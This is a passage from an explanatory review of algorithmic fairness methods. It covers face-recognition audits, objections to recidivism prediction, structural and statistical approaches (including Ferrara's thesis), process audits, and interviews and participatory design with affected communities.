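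Efforts to close an accuracy gap can also expose more people to data collection. Raji and colleagues describe a startup's deal with the government of Zimbabwe to collect the faces of millions of citizens from sources such as street cameras and a national face database. They warn that improving a product this way, without consent, can exploit the people whose faces are collected.

Ovalle and colleagues extend the objection to research, criticising the use of recidivism prediction, which estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, as a standard test for fairness methods. The records used for these predictions reflect selective policing, and in their view the task itself supports mass imprisonment. Kong asks whether such a tool could instead help people avoid returning to crime by addressing problems such as poverty and addiction.

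The case for testing is strongest when the system will be used anyway. If a laboratory had refused to test the British police software, the searches would still have gone ahead, and the public might never have learned about the false matches for Black women. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who lost access to their accounts because of faulty face-analysis software. Testing the software on transgender people beforehand might have revealed the problem.

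It also matters which error a developer reduces. Reducing false matches protects people the police aren't looking for, while reducing missed matches helps the police find more of the people they want. A police force could reduce false matches for Black women without also trying to reduce missed matches for Black men. Whether the police should try to close the gap in missed matches depends on whether the searches are justified, which error rates don't measure.

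Good audit results can also make a product seem more acceptable than it is. Raji and colleagues note that several legislative proposals treated good results as grounds for approving face-analysis software. They argue that an audit can be a reason to delay or stop a product's release, but is not enough to justify releasing it. A tester could make this clear by reporting separately on whether the product should exist and how accurate it is.

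### Combining statistics with structural analysis

Some researchers try to both examine structures and measure groups. Mirsch (2025) proposes ten criteria for designing, assessing and deploying systems. They are based on intersectional feminist theory and an earlier account of "substantive" fairness, which covers the inequalities around a system as well as formal equality. Such criteria can lead a team to ask about inequality before it chooses a metric, but only evidence from real products can show whether the answers reduce harm.

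Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, submitted in June, combines the two approaches more technically. The statistical part includes the test that adapts to group size and a method for checking how a model reaches its decisions. For example, a lending model might raise women's scores more than men's for long employment but lower them more for gaps between jobs, and the two effects could cancel out to produce equal approval rates.

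To detect this, a second program tries to guess each applicant's group from how much each piece of information contributed to the decision. If it guesses better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. But women may have more gaps in employment, which could also make the guesses accurate. Someone still has to decide whether the lender should count those gaps.

The structural part of the thesis covers networks and rankings, where one person's result depends on their connections to others. For example, a navigation app that minimises overall travel time could direct customers away from shops in particular neighbourhoods, and an error rate for individual drivers would not show this. Ferrara recognises that networks can reflect historical and social divisions, but uses "structural" more narrowly than Kong, whose sense of the word includes questions such as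 who owns the app and who decides what it should optimise.

Raji and colleagues show that some of those human choices can also be counted. They examined which celebrities Microsoft and Clarifai had chosen for products that identify famous people. About 37% of the Microsoft celebrities they could trace were white and 21% were Black, compared with 75% and 8% for Clarifai. These figures are estimates, based partly on celebrity fan websites. An accuracy test on celebrities already in the system could not have revealed whom the companies had left out.

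They also recommend auditing how a company works as well as what its product does. Their evidence comes from tax authorities in Australia and Malaysia, which checked companies' procedures for complying with tax law in addition to the documents they submitted. Companies audited this way later paid more of the tax they owed. This makes the idea plausible for AI, although tax authorities have legal powers that most outside auditors of AI lack.

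### Interviews and participation

Interviews are most useful when a group is too small to measure or a harm has no name. Wang recommends them for small groups and for varied ones. Disabled people, for instance, have very different needs, and interviews could show an evaluator how to divide the category.

In the algebra example, testers who talked to a dozen transgender students might learn about the misgendering and how it affected the students' willingness to use the chatbot. They would not learn how often the misgendering happens, whether it is more common for Black students, or whether the next version of the chatbot is better. To find out, they could define misgendering with the students and count cases in a larger set of conversations.

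Participation goes further by giving affected people a say in the design. Kong wants researchers working on a recidivism tool to discuss it extensively with defendants, prisoners, social workers, judges and lawyers. Ovalle and colleagues favour designing systems with the communities that AI has harmed instead of relying on researchers' assumptions about them. People involved early enough can object to the task itself before a company spends money building the product.

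The few people who take part in a consultation can't speak for everyone in their group, and those with the most to fear from the police or an employer may stay away. Prisoners and judges may want incompatible things, and discussion alone does not determine whose view should prevail. A company can also hold a consultation and then ignore it. Outsiders could more easily judge whether it had if the company published what participants asked for and what it changed in response, alongside the error rates for each group.
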